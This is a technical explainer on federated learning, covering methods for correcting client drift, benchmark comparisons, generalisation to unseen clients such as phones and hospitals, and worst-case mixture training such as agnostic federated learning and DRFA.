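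Suppose the server broadcasts 0.8 to the two clients and all records start at zero. The first round is identical to FedAvg, and the model falls to 0.639. The clients estimate their slopes from how far they moved and record 0.52 and −0.20, which average 0.16. In the next round, the correction lowers client 1's slope by 0.36 and raises client 2's by the same amount. Client 1 now stops at 0.457, whereas it would have reached 0.223 without the correction. The averaged model rises to 0.683, then to 0.736, 0.769, 0.786 and 0.794 in later rounds. SCAFFOLD settles at exactly 0.8. By then the records are 0.8 and −0.8, the clients' true slopes at that point, so both corrected slopes are zero and local training no longer moves the model.

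Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SCAFFOLD's convergence rate does not depend on gradient dissimilarity. They tested it on handwritten characters, using a linear classifier and 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. The table gives the number of rounds each method needed to reach 50% accuracy. Every method except the single-step baseline used five local passes.

| Method | Data sorted by class | 10% shuffled, the rest sorted | Fully shuffled |
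|---|---|---|---|
| One full-data step per round | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedProx (μ = 1) | over 1,000 | 794 | 351 |
| SCAFFOLD | 152 | 20 | 10 |

FedProx might have done better with a tuned μ. The middle column may matter most in practice, because few real clients have data as skewed as the sorted split. With only a tenth of the data shuffled, FedAvg was ten times as fast as the single-step method, and SCAFFOLD saved a further 14 rounds. SCAFFOLD's gain in final accuracy was also small for a two-layer neural network trained on the same split (84.2% against 82.8% for FedAvg).

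SCAFFOLD doubles FedAvg's communication because the server and clients exchange records as well as models. *Stochastic Controlled Averaging for Federated Learning with Communication Compression* (2023) gives an equivalent version in which each client uploads a single vector, from which the server can compute both updates. The server still sends two vectors to each client, so the total is three, compared with two for FedAvg.

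The records are harder to manage on phones. A client's record starts at zero, so in its first round the correction adds c without removing any of the client's own bias. A phone that takes part only once therefore never gets the benefit, and one that returns after a long gap has an out-of-date record. The theoretical bound on the number of rounds reflects this problem, since it includes the number of clients divided by the number sampled per round. With a million phones and a thousand sampled per round, that term alone is 1,000 rounds. A group of twenty hospitals that all take part in every round doesn't have this problem.

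### FedNova: averaging per step of work

SCAFFOLD deals with differences in the clients' gradients. FedNova, from Wang, Liu and colleagues, instead corrects for differences in how much training they do. If client k holds a share pₖ of the data and takes τₖ local steps, the server computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + τ̄ Σₖ pₖ (wᵏ − wₜ)/τₖ

where τ̄ = Σₖ pₖτₖ is the average number of steps. Dividing by τₖ turns each client's total movement into movement per step, and multiplying by τ̄ restores the overall size of the update.

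In the earlier example, the second client takes three steps for every one the first takes, so τ̄ is 2. The server therefore doubles the first client's movement and multiplies the second's by two thirds. With small steps, the model then settles near 0.5, the true optimum, instead of 0.75.

FedNova needs almost no extra communication or computation, but it fixes only this bias. If all clients take the same number of steps, it is identical to FedAvg, and the original two clients still end up at 0.604.

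FedNova's gains are largest when the amount of local work varies a lot. On CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, Wang, Liu and colleagues had each client make between two and five passes over its data per round, chosen at random. FedAvg reached 64.2% accuracy, FedProx 63.7% and FedNova 73.2%. SCAFFOLD reached 74.7% but needed twice the communication. Combining FedNova with SCAFFOLD-style corrections and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raised accuracy to 79.2%.

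### Sharing a small common dataset

Another approach is to make the clients' data more similar instead of correcting the training. Zhao and colleagues proposed that the server collect a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every class and send it to all clients, which mix it with their own data.

Zhao and colleagues tested data sharing on ten clients, each holding 4,000 CIFAR-10 images from a single class. Without sharing, accuracy was about 44%. Giving every client a common set of 4,000 images, equal to 10% of the clients' combined data, raised it to 74.1%. Accuracy was almost the same when each client received a random half of that set, along with a model already trained on the whole set. The researchers therefore describe the gain as 30 points for only 5% of the data.

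That description is generous, since a client with 4,000 images of its own that receives 2,000 more gets a third of its training data from the server. More importantly, the model that the server trained on the common set alone was about 60% accurate. A developer with such a dataset could therefore beat the 44% without any federated learning, and the clients' data adds closer to 14 points than to 30.

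How much privacy clients lose depends on where the shared data come from. Zhao and colleagues say the shared set is not sensitive because it is separate from the clients' data. This is true of public photographs, but public data may not exist for private messages or rare diseases. If the developer has to collect examples from some of the clients, those clients lose the protection federated learning was supposed to give them, and every other client receives their data. Li and colleagues object to sending local data to a server for this reason, and add that assembling a suitable public set takes considerable effort.

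### Starting from a pretrained model

A server with suitable public data can also pretrain the model on that data, without sending any examples to clients. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared pretrained and random starting points on four standard federated datasets. Pretraining made the final models up to 40% more accurate and shortened training. It also reduced the effect of differences in clients' data and computing power, which surprised the researchers.

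The two-client example can't reproduce this benefit, because FedAvg settles at 0.604 from any starting point. But neural networks have many possible solutions, and the starting point affects which one training finds. A pretrained network may already have features that suit every client, in which case each client has less to change and can drift less.

Pretraining does not fully protect a model from heterogeneous data, as Zhao and colleagues found with CIFAR-10. Their pretrained spoken-keyword network also lost accuracy when each client held only one class, but its 63.6% was still far above the 40.8% that FedAvg reached from a random start.

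Chen, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Initialization Is Critical*, apply the idea to forecasting electricity demand, where households respond differently to the weather and peak at different hours. They pretrain on public demand data when these are available. For cases without such data, they propose starting clients from models progressively adapted during the round, rather than from the same global model. Both strategies reduced drift and forecasting errors on real smart-meter data. Passing models from client to client would presumably make each round slower, since clients could no longer all train at once.

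### Training for flat minima

A minimum is flat if the loss changes little when the parameters move a short distance. Averaging moves every client's parameters, so it should do less damage if each client has found a flat minimum. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a common way to look for one. In federated learning each client solves

min over w of max over ‖e‖ ≤ r of Fₖ(w + e)

where e is a small change to the parameters and r limits its size. To approximate this, the client takes a step uphill from w, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original w. The structure resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the parameters and not to the input.

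The uphill step requires a second gradient computation. Yuan and colleagues measured 8.1 seconds per round on CIFAR-10 for FedSAM, the federated version of SAM, compared with 5.5 for FedAvg. FedSAM was also less accurate than FedAvg in five of six settings, possibly because each client seeks a flat region of its own loss, which may be steep for another client. These results come from one small network, so they are stronger evidence against FedSAM as a low-compute, general remedy than against seeking flat minima.

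### How the methods compare on the same data

The results for FedSAM come from a 2026 comparison of ten methods by Yuan and colleagues. They trained a 20-layer residual network for 300 rounds, with ten of the 100 clients taking part in each round. They tuned the learning rate and other settings of each existing method separately on each dataset.

FedDyn extends FedProx's penalty with a term that each client updates during training, so that the local and global optima gradually align. FedCM mixes the direction of recent global updates into every local step. SpecGradFilter, Yuan and colleagues' own method, removes the lowest 5% of frequencies from the gradients of the convolutional layers, because they found that gradients differed most between clients at low frequencies.

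The table shows test accuracy in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, α = 0.6 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.6 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | Tiny-ImageNet, α = 0.6 | Tiny-ImageNet, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.0 | 58.4 | 35.4 | 28.9 | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| FedProx | 77.0 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 25.5 |
| SCAFFOLD | 78.2 | 56.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 27.2 |
| FedSAM | 75.9 | 57.1 | 35.6 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 25.6 |
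| FedDyn | 82.2 | 69.3 | 42.8 | 34.5 | 35.1 | 30.3 |
| FedCM | 84.0 | 66.6 | 38.3 | 28.2 | 22.6 | 14.3 |
| SpecGradFilter | 85.1 | 78.1 | 46.0 | 40.2 | 36.7 | 31.6 |

FedProx was barely distinguishable from FedAvg, even with a tuned penalty. Three other methods, which only change the weights in the average, also stayed within about a point of FedAvg. FedNova was not included, but it would have been identical to FedAvg because every client had the same number of images and took the same number of steps. FedCM was the best existing method on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.6 and by far the worst on Tiny-ImageNet. FedDyn was the best existing method in the other five settings and is probably the safest choice of the group.

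SCAFFOLD did much worse here than its theory suggests. When ten of 100 clients take part in each round, a client waits ten rounds on average between turns, so stale records are a likely cause. The network matters too. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg by about two points with an 18-layer residual network and lost by almost four with a wider one.

SpecGradFilter performed best in every test, but its designers ran the comparison, and some of their other results are puzzling. The method still added 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 when the clients' data were nearly identical, so reducing the effects of heterogeneity cannot be the whole explanation. The gain also vanished when they shuffled the order of the weights before filtering. With a vision transformer, the gain was under three points.

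Even eliminating heterogeneity would not have closed the gap to central training in these experiments. FedAvg reached 81.3% on CIFAR-10 with nearly identical clients, while central training reached 92.9%.

The best method depends on the data. In *FedIncome* (2026), Amed, Sen and Banerjee split more than a million US loan records by state to simulate 50 lenders, and compared five aggregation methods for estimating borrowers' incomes. FedNova performed best, which makes sense when clients differ so much in size. It explained 60.8% of the variation in income among later borrowers, compared with 61.9% for a model trained on the pooled records. That gap of about one percentage point left little room for a better correction to improve the result.

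Pang and colleagues conclude that no aggregation strategy is best for all data, and note that a method's settings often matter more than the choice of method. When they asked GPT-4.1, a language model, to choose a strategy, it recommended FedProx for both moderate and severe label skew, but with a stronger penalty for the moderate case, when the severe case calls for the stronger one. An automated search over eight training runs worked better and nearly matched the results of a 50-run search.

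For developers who can use a large pretrained model, the choice among these corrections may matter less. The pretrained model in *Federated Lightweight Fine-Tuning* was 16 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 than the best model in the table. The two models differ in more than pretraining, but the gap is a reason to try a pretrained start before a more elaborate optimiser. It is less clear whether the corrections still help when training starts from a pretrained model. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues recommended testing every new method from both random and pretrained starts, but Yuan and colleagues' comparison reports no results from pretrained starts.

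### What a perfect correction leaves unsolved

All these methods are designed to reach, or at least approach, the model with the lowest average loss on the training clients. In the two-client example, SCAFFOLD reaches this optimum at 0.8, where client 1 has a loss of 0.32 and client 2 has a loss of 0.08. If the people who later use the model all resemble client 1, removing the drift has made the model worse for them, because FedAvg's answer of 0.604 gives a loss of 0.18. A public dataset or a pretrained model may bring in information about people outside the federation, but nothing in the training objective rewards the model for keeping it.

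A lower average loss on ordinary inputs does not protect a model against altered ones. Mądry and colleagues used a single-step attack to make an MNIST network misclassify nearly every digit, even though the network was trained centrally and so had no client drift.

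## Why an averaged model can fail on devices it was not trained on

Suppose a federated model serves three groups of people. It misclassifies 5% of the first group's inputs, 10% of the second's and 40% of the third's, and the groups supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the training data. Its average error on that data is

0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 10%

The same model is wrong on 18.3% of inputs when the groups are equally common, and on 40% when only the third group uses it.

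Better optimisation may not help. Suppose the only way to reduce the third group's error to 30% is to let the first group's rise to 7%. The average training error would then be 10.2%, so an algorithm that finds the optimum would keep the original model, even though the alternative would err on only 15.7% of inputs in the equally divided population. Groups conflict in this way when the model is too small to fit them all well, or when they give different labels to inputs that the model cannot tell apart. Even without a conflict, the model may do badly on the third group because that group supplies so few examples.

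The error on any mixture of these three groups is between 5% and 40%. Agnostic federated learning trains the model for the worst mixture instead of the average one. But the training error does not limit the error on a fourth group that supplied no data.

### Unseen examples and unseen clients

A model that does worse in use than in training may have memorised its training examples, or it may have met unfamiliar people. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, worked out how to measure these effects separately. They treat clients as random draws from a large population, and each client's examples as draws from that client's own distribution. They then compare the model's average loss on the participating clients' training examples (F_train), on new examples from the same clients (F_val), and on examples from clients that took no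 part (F_new):

out-of-sample gap = F_val − F_train

participation gap = F_new − F_val

The out-of-sample gap is ordinary overfitting. The participation gap is zero if all clients have the same distribution, so it comes from heterogeneity. (Terminology is a trap here: according to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), some researchers call the out-of-sample gap the "participation error".)

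To estimate both gaps, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues set aside a fifth of the clients and some examples from each remaining client. Most experiments make only one of these splits. Setting aside only clients gives the sum of the two gaps, and setting aside only examples misses the participation gap.

They trained models on six tasks, using versions of FedAvg with momentum or adaptive step sizes on the server. The handwriting and text data came already divided by person or by Shakespearean role. CIFAR has no natural clients, so they built some by grouping images that look alike. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and gaps in percentage points:

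| Task | Training examples | New examples, same clients | New clients | Participation gap | Same gap after central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Handwritten characters | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
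| Stack Overflow, next word | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The participation gaps are modest, and on every task except digits they are smaller than the gaps from overfitting to examples. Still, the model makes almost three times as many errors on digits from new writers as on digits from participating writers (1.1% against 0.4%). The last column shows that the participation gap is about as large when one computer trains on all the participants' pooled data. Averaging therefore does not cause the gap, which arises because the model has learned from some people and not from others.

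Average accuracy may hide worse results for individual clients. On the digit task, accuracy at the fifth percentile was 100% among clients that had taken part in training and 91.7% among those that had not. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues conclude that accuracy has a longer lower tail among new clients, but this conclusion rests heavily on the digit task, where a single mistake in twelve examples would give 91.7%. On the other five tasks, the difference at the fifth percentile was two percentage points or less.

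Training on more clients raised accuracy on new ones and tended to narrow the gap. Having more data was not the only reason. One experiment on digits kept the total number of training examples fixed while raising the share of clients taking part from 5%, with 128 examples each, to 80%, with eight each. The model trained on more clients did better on both new clients and new examples from the participants.

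The gap almost disappeared when they divided the digits by label instead of by writer, even though class proportions then differed more between clients. A simulated client with mostly sixes gets them from all the writers, so a few such clients together cover nearly every handwriting style. Most results on client drift use Dirichlet splits, which also divide data by label, so they provide very little evidence about how well a model will work for new people.

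### Which phones take part

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues chose at random which clients to leave out of training, but real federations don't exclude clients at random. Phones in Google's system train only while charging on an unmetered network, so most of them take part at night. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that in some countries most people rarely have access to such a network. Google also required a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory.

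The mix of phones also changes with the time of day, as Google found when it trained a model to decide which search suggestions its keyboard should show. Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) report in *Applied Federated Learning* that the model's loss rose during the North American day and fell at night. The few phones that trained by day were unusual. Some probably had old batteries that needed extra charging, and many were in or near India, where phones often come set to American English and so passed the language filter.

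In federated training, Google's model appeared to raise the click rate on suggestions by 17.4%, but after launch the gain was 14.5%. With a stricter threshold for showing suggestions, the expected gain was 42.2% and the actual gain was 34.0%. The model was still a clear improvement on what it replaced. Google had deployed it to all phones, including those with too little memory to train, and Yang, Andrew and colleagues suggest that the memory, charging and network requirements for training explain part of the shortfall. They did not test these explanations, and users' behaviour may also have changed between training and launch. But evaluation on phones that meet the same conditions as the training phones could not have revealed such a bias.

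Skewed availability changes what the algorithm optimises. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FEDERAGE*, proved that if a server averages whatever models reach it, training on convex losses converges to the minimum of

Σₖ pₖ Fₖ(w), with pₖ = P(client k takes part)/M

where M is the number of clients per round. The two clients with minima at 0 and 1 show how much this can matter. Suppose one of them trains in each round, taking a single step, and client 1 is the one available three quarters of the time. The model then fluctuates around 0.571 instead of 0.8, and client 2's loss there is 0.37 instead of 0.08. There is no client drift to correct, since each client takes only one step.

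This is probably why SCAFFOLD, in Rahimi and Kalogerias's experiment on pictures of clothing, was much less accurate for the three clients that seldom took part, although its average accuracy was adequate. A server that knew the participation probabilities could give rare clients more weight, but no weighting can help people whose phones never take part.

*Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a keyboard app to log the charging, network and screen state of 136,000 phones for a week, to find out how uneven participation is. The app's users were mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America. Later studies of traces from this kind of logging found that phones are available rarely and briefly. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) reports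 that 213 of 1,000 devices were available less than 5% of the time. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) reports that up to 70% of clients were available for less than ten minutes.

Yang, Wang and colleagues replayed their traces in simulated training on four tasks. The most active 30% of phones did 81% of the computation, compared with 54% when every phone was always available. More than 30% of phones had never taken part by the time the model reached its target accuracy.

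The relative loss of accuracy averaged between 0.5% and 4% on three public datasets and 9.2% on text from the keyboard app. In one comparison on the keyboard text, accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 8.15% to 7.47%, which is less than a percentage point. On handwritten characters, accuracy for the phone at the tenth percentile did not change.

The simulation assigned availability to clients at random, which removes any link between when people charge their phones and what they type. For the keyboard text, however, Yang, Wang and colleagues could keep each person's own schedule and data together, and the results barely changed. This is fairly good evidence that availability did limited harm among one app's users, but it doesn't cover people who have no wifi or whose phones are too old to train a model.

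### How much cameras differ

In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) isolated the feature shift that comes from cameras. They mounted nine phones from Samsung, LG and Google on a tripod in a dark room and used each to photograph the same pictures, drawn from 12 classes, on a monitor. They then trained each federated model on clients with one type of phone and tested it on the other eight.

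Accuracy fell by 19.4% on average when a model trained on one phone was tested on another. This seems to be a relative fall, since the paper reports other changes that way. The smallest loss was 1.0%, from Google's Pixel 2 to its Pixel 5, and the largest was 50.7%, from Samsung's Galaxy S9 to its S22. The loss also depended on which phone in a pair was used for training. A model trained on the LG G7 lost 32.7% on the Pixel 5, while one trained on the Pixel 5 lost 20.0% on the G7.

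Both the sensor and the software contribute to the loss of accuracy. The average losses were larger with raw sensor data, between 32% and 56% depending on the phone tested, so the phones' image processing must remove some of the differences between sensors. But it also adds its own differences. Leaving out white balance, which corrects the colour of the light, cut accuracy by 56%, and leaving out the adjustment of brightness tones cut it by 49%. These two tests exaggerate the problem, because real phones adjust colour differently but do not skip the step.

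When Kim and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of phones that followed market share, accuracy on the seven less common phones was 3.2% to 16.9% below that on the two most common. But including a phone in training, even as one of the more common types, did not guarantee good accuracy on it. The S22 was the third most common phone in training and had the lowest accuracy. When the researchers left out one phone type at a time, accuracy on the missing phone fell for the S9, as expected, but rose for three older phones.

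Correcting client drift did not solve this either. SCAFFOLD raised average accuracy across phones from FedAvg's 64.0% to 66.2%, but the lowest accuracy on any phone fell from 61.2% to 57.5%. A simpler method, randomly changing the white balance and brightness curve of images during local training, raised the average to 66.8% and the lowest to 63.8%. HeteroSwitch, which applies these changes selectively and also averages model weights during local training, reached 67.4% and 64.7%. Changing the white balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors, so it is an affine shift, which some federated methods train against directly.

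HeteroSwitch barely improved on FedAvg when tested on Flair, a collection of users' own photographs from more than a thousand types of device. Its average precision was 47.8%, against 47.7% for FedAvg, although its results varied a little less between devices. The dark-room experiment shows that differences between cameras alone can greatly reduce performance, but it probably overstates how much federated models lose in ordinary use, because a real federation already contains many kinds of camera.

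### How much hospitals differ

Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and treatment methods. *Cyst-X* (2025) trained networks to judge the risk of pancreatic cysts from MRI scans, leaving out one hospital at a time for testing. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On one type of scan, a network trained on pooled data scored 0.813 at familiar hospitals. At unseen hospitals it scored 0.775 when the researchers combined all patients, and 0.712 when they gave each hospital equal weight.

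Federated models at first did much worse. FedProx had a combined AUC of 0.624 across patients from the unseen hospitals, which rose to 0.782 after the researchers recalibrated each model's scores without using data from the hospital it had left out. Recalibration normally changes the scale of a model's scores but not how it ranks patients. The combined AUC, however, compares scores from different models, one for each hospital left out, so differences in scale can lower it even if each model ranks its own patients well. Much of the apparent failure therefore probably came from differences in scale. These would still matter to a hospital that treats every patient whose score exceeds a fixed threshold.

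### Why federated models often generalise better anyway

Many medical studies reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that federated models generalise better than models from a single hospital. Usually both findings are true, because they answer different questions. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* has results that support both. Two Florida centres, in Gainesville and Jacksonville, trained models to predict long stays in intensive care:

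| Model | AUC in Gainesville | AUC in Jacksonville |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Gainesville | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Trained in Jacksonville | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Federated (SCAFFOLD) | 0.90 | 0.87 |

In Jacksonville, the federated model was much better than the one imported from Gainesville but slightly worse than the local one.

A simple calculation shows when to expect each result. Suppose K hospitals each estimate their average length of stay from n patients, and a federated estimate averages their answers. Let τ² be the variance of the true averages between hospitals and σ² the variance between patients within a hospital. With K = 20, n = 50, τ² = 1 and σ² = 100, the expected squared errors are as follows:

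| Estimate | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital's estimate, used at a new hospital | 2τ² + σ²/n | 4.00 |
| Federated estimate, used at a new hospital | τ²(1 + 1/K) + σ²/(Kn) | 1.15 |
| Federated estimate, used at a participating hospital | τ²(1 − 1/K) + σ²/(Kn) | 1.05 |
| New hospital's own estimate from 50 patients | σ²/50 | 2.00 |
| New hospital's own estimate from 500 patients | σ²/500 | 0.20 |

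The federated estimate beats an imported one because averaging cancels much of the noise and many of the hospitals' peculiarities. It still does worse at a new hospital than at a participating one. This participation gap is 2τ²/K, so it shrinks as more hospitals join. Once the new hospital has records for about 87 patients, its own estimate is better.

Neural networks need far more than 87 patients, but results from real hospitals follow the same pattern. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared local and federated models at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federation raised a neural network's AUC by 0.060 on average, and the significant gains were concentrated at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Logistic regression, which has fewer parameters to learn, gained only 0.002. *Federated generative event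 models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) found that federated models had no consistent advantage over models trained on a hospital's complete records and helped most clearly where local data were scarce.

The largest of these comparisons is more favourable to collaboration. Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, predicted kidney injury after heart surgery, using 66,166 operations at 31 US hospitals. On later patients at the training hospitals, local models had an AUC of 0.770, a federated model 0.826 and a model trained on pooled records 0.856. For any kidney injury, a local model beat the federated one at only one hospital. For more serious injuries, local models did better at four or five hospitals, generally the largest, and by small margins. Five hospitals had too few cases to train a local model.

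At four hospitals outside the training set, the federated model scored 0.865 and the pooled one 0.882. These hospitals had different patients and fewer cases of kidney injury, so the higher scores don't mean that the models worked better at hospitals they weren't trained on. Because Cao and colleagues combined the predictions of separately trained models instead of averaging their parameters, their results are good evidence for learning from many hospitals, but not for FedAvg in particular.

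Direct evidence on averaged parameters is more mixed. *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk* reports that when three German hospitals trained a skin-cancer model together, AUC rose by 63% in Munich but fell by up to 2% in Cologne and Bonn. In *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, federated models did better than a model trained on pooled data when tested at clinics not used for training. The researchers hypothesize that noise from averaging keeps the model from fitting the training clinics too closely.

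Training on more sites usually helps, with diminishing returns. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports that federation's gain in AUC at 26 unseen clinics grew from 0.041 with three training sites to 0.097 with 50, although results varied widely between clinics. Cao and colleagues got about half the benefit of their 23-hospital network from four hospitals. In the length-of-stay example, adding hospitals cannot bring the error at a new one below τ², the variance between hospitals, without some information about the new hospital itself.

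## Training for the worst mixture of clients or the worst shift in inputs

Besides recruiting more clients, developers can prepare a model for people outside the federation by training it to lower the loss under the worst conditions in a chosen set, instead of the average loss. The set can contain different mixtures of the training clients or different distortions of their inputs. Both approaches are forms of minimax training, like the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but they use the worst case for a whole population or a whole device rather than for a single image.

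### Minimising the loss of the worst mixture

Suppose the earlier model, A, has error rates of 5%, 10% and 40% on three groups, and model B has error rates of 12%, 13% and 20% on the same groups.

| Mixture of the three groups | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% (the training data) | 10% | 13.1% |
| Equal shares | 18.3% | 15% |
| Third group only | 40% | 20% |

FedAvg's objective favours A because it uses the mixture in the training data. If the first group stays twice as large as the second, B becomes the better model once the third group makes up more than 22% of users.

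Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, proposed a method for developers who don't know the future mixture. It looks for the w that solves

min over w of max over allowed λ of Σₖ λₖFₖ(w)

where the mixture weights λₖ are non-negative and add up to one. If the developer allows every mixture, the inner maximum is simply the loss of the worst client, since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. B wins under this objective, with 20% against 40%, and no mixture of the three groups can push its error above 20%.

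Mohri and colleagues give the example of a federation made up mostly of expensive phones. Software engineers and other technical people own 70% of these phones, but only 5% of the cheaper phones that most people have. A model trained on the average of the federation's data would mainly suit the technical users.

In the example of two clients with minima at 0 and 1, the worst client's loss is lowest at w = 2/3, where both clients have a loss of 0.222. Compared with the minimum of the average loss at w = 0.8, client 1's loss falls from 0.32, client 2's rises from 0.08, and the average rises from 0.2 to 0.222.

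To find such a point, the server adjusts λ and w together. At every step it moves w down the gradient of the weighted loss and adds a multiple of each client's loss to that client's weight. It then projects the weights onto the nearest non-negative set that sums to one. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the losses are model A's error rates, and the multiple is 1. The addition gives 0.65, 0.40 and 0.50, which sum to 1.55, so the projection subtracts a third of the 0.55 excess from each, leaving 0.467, 0.217 and 0.317. The third group's weight has roughly tripled in one step, and it keeps growing relative to the others until their losses are as high as the third group's.

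### What the average user loses

Mohri and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each divided into two or three domains, which are groups of data from one or more clients. The first task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with separate domains for people with and without doctorates. The second was to tell shirts, pullovers and T-shirts apart, with one domain per garment. The third was to predict the next word in film dialogue and in written documents, scored by perplexity, which is lower for better models.

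| Task and worst domain | Average training, all data | Average training, worst domain | Agnostic training, all data | Agnostic training, worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (doctorates), accuracy | 82.1% | 69.6% | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Clothing (shirts), accuracy | 81.8% | 71.2% | 82.3% | 74.5% |
| Text (documents), perplexity | 68.2 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 86.3 |

Agnostic training improved the worst domain every time, but the harm elsewhere varied. On clothing there was none. On text, perplexity fell by 11% for documents and rose by 26% for dialogue. On the income task, accuracy rose by about two points for people with doctorates and fell by about two points for everyone else, but only 413 of the 32,561 people in the training data had doctorates. In a population of 10,000 with the same proportions, agnostic training would make two or three fewer mistakes about people with doctorates and about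 200 more about everyone else. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who will use the model, since it makes sense for a university payroll office but very little sense for a national survey.

The guarantee for new data also weakens when a domain is small. The sampling error in Mohri and colleagues' bound grows with √(Σₖ λₖ²/nₖ), where λₖ is the weight on domain k and nₖ is its number of examples. This quantity is 1/√n when the weights match each domain's share of the n training examples, but rises to 1/√nₖ when all the weight falls on domain k. Putting all the weight on the doctorates makes it about nine times larger. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that a phone typically has only a few hundred examples, so the bound is loose if every phone is its own domain, however many phones there are.

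Mohri and colleagues recommend grouping clients into larger domains, for example by native language or by the app in which people type, and suggest penalising mixtures that are far from the training mixture. Both changes make the estimates more reliable, but both can hide poor performance for some people. For example, a model can have a good average across a large domain and still perform poorly for a small group within it.

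The bound also gives little protection to people unlike any of the training clients. For a population that is not a mixture of the domains, it adds the largest possible loss multiplied by the population's distance from the nearest mixture. If the population and that mixture have no examples in common, this distance is 2, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and is uninformative.

### Doing it with fewer rounds

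Agnostic federated learning updates λ after every gradient step, which requires a round of communication each time. Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, let clients take τ local steps between updates. Their algorithm, DRFA, works as follows:

1. The server picks m of the N clients at random, with probabilities given by λ, and sends them the global model and a random step number t′ between 1 and τ.
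2. The clients take τ local steps. Each returns its final model and a snapshot of its model at step t′.
3. The server averages the final models without weights, because λ has already decided who takes part. This average is the new global model.
4. The server averages the snapshots too, and sends the result to m clients picked uniformly at random. They report their losses on it.
5. The server multiplies each reported loss by τN/m and a step size, adds it to that client's weight and projects the weights as before.

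The snapshot stands in for the updates that the server skipped. If the server had communicated with clients at every step, it would have added up the losses at all τ steps. Multiplying the loss at one random step by τ gives the same sum on average, but the estimate gets noisier as τ grows.

For convex losses, DRFA needs on the order of T^(3/4) rounds for T local steps, and its error bound shrinks as 1/T^(3/8) instead of 1/√T. Ignoring constants, 10,000 local steps would take 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000, but the error bound would be about three times as large. For neural networks, the corresponding bound shrinks only as 1/T^(1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

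Deng and colleagues compared the methods on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using a linear classifier and ten clients that each held one class of garment. The worst client was therefore the one with the hardest garment to classify. DRFA needed the fewest rounds to reach 50% accuracy on that client, while FedAvg had not reached it after 300 rounds. Over the first 100 rounds, DRFA's average accuracy was as good as FedAvg's. The result is encouraging for classes that FedAvg neglects, but it doesn't show how well DRFA would work for new people.

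Drift persists in minimax training. *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity* (Sharma, Panda and Joshi, 2023) showed that plain averaging again optimises the wrong objective if clients make unequal progress between rounds. The paper applies the same correction as FedNova.

But changing λ can sometimes make up for drift. Suppose the two clients in the running example take ten local steps of 0.1, and the server updates λ slowly, using the losses of each round's global model. The client weights keep changing until the two losses are equal, which happens only when the model's parameter is 2/3. The weights settle at 0.43 and 0.57, instead of the 0.67 and 0.33 that single steps would give, and this difference cancels the drift. This works because the model has only one parameter. In a neural network, many models can give two clients equal losses, and most of them have higher losses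 than the best one.

### When the server does not know who is available

DRFA assumes that the server can call on whichever client it picks. Phones that are rarely on wifi may not answer. Rahimi and Kalogerias designed FedeRage for servers that have to average whatever arrives and don't know how often each client is available. (They call this "agnostic" too, but they mean ignorance of who takes part in training, where Mohri and colleagues mean ignorance of who will use the model.)

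FedeRage minimises a blend of two quantities:

(1 − a) × average loss + a × average loss over the worst share q of batches

The second quantity is known in finance as the conditional value at risk. It is the highest average loss that reweighting the batches can produce if no batch's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/q. FedeRage therefore also trains for a worst mixture, but only among mixtures fairly close to the one that client availability produces. With q = 0.1, a client that supplies 1% of the training batches can count for at most 10% of the mixture.

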